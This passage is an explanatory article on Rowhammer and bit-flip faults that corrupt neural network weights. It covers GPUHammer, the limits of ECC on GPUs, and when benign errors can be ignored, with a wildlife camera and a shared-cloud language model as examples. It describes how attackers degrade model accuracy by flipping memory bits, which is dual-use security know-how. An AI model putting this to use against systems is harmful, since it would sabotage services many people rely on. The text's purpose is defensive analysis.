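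In most of the networks that Hong and colleagues tested, nearly half the weights contained at least one bit whose flip removed more than 10% of the accuracy. Random flips can still have a mild effect, because if half the weights have one such bit among 32, a random flip hits one only about 1.6% of the time. Limiting the activations to a narrow range cut the share of vulnerable weights in AlexNet from 47% to 3%, and storing weights with fewer bits had a similar effect in small digit classifiers. Either change would greatly reduce the damage from accidental flips, but would protect less against an attacker, who needs to find only one vulnerable weight.

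*GPUHammer* (2025) extended these attacks from ordinary computer memory to GPUs. It demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on an Nvidia GPU's memory and reduced the accuracy of neural networks by up to 80%. ECC was an effective defence at the time, and Nvidia recommended switching it on, but in 2026 Lin and colleagues showed that it no longer suffices on the GPUs they tested. They caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four GPU models with ECC off. With ECC on, they still caused errors that it could not correct and a few that it did not detect.

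Detecting every error and stopping is a poor defence here, because the attacker can shut the system down by causing errors. With ECC on, one GPU had an average of one uncorrectable error an hour. If each takes 20 minutes to recover from, the GPU is out of use for a quarter of the time.

Ignoring harmless flips is also a mistake, because they may reveal the attack. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found roughly 190,000 flips in the memory they tested, but only 387 pairs and two triples fell within the same protected block. ECC would have corrected nearly all the others, and the GPU counts the errors it corrects. A sudden rise in that count would be a warning even if every prediction were still right.

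A range check gives limited protection, since an attacker who knows the limits can look for a harmful change that stays within them. Comparing the weights with a clean copy catches those changes too. Many devices are unlikely to face such an attack, because Rowhammer requires the attacker to run a program on the same machine. This is realistic on a shared cloud server but much less so on a camera that runs only its maker's software.

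### Conditions for ignoring benign errors

An engineer can reasonably let benign errors pass, without stopping or repeating the inference, under these conditions:

- The test for a changed outcome includes every result that other software uses, including confidence scores and alarms.
- The error disappears with the current input, or a separate check covers stored weights and other lasting data.
- Someone tests the chips and safety mechanisms regularly and keeps a record of any benign errors that the system notices.
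- Ignoring them brings a real saving, either because the selective check is much cheaper than a full one or because alarms are frequent or stop the hardware.
- Engineers have measured the detector's coverage with realistic faults, on the current version of the network.
- No attacker can run programs on the same hardware.

A wildlife camera that sorts pictures by species could meet all six. It might run at low voltage to save its battery, use only the predicted species, reload its weights every night from a protected copy, and run a few test pictures each morning. Repeating the computation after every small error would drain the battery with no benefit.

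Few of these premises hold for a language model on a shared cloud GPU. Its weights may stay in memory for weeks, other customers may run programs on the same chip, and a defective chip may produce answers for thousands of people. The operator can still keep an answer that an error did not change, but should record the error and find its source.
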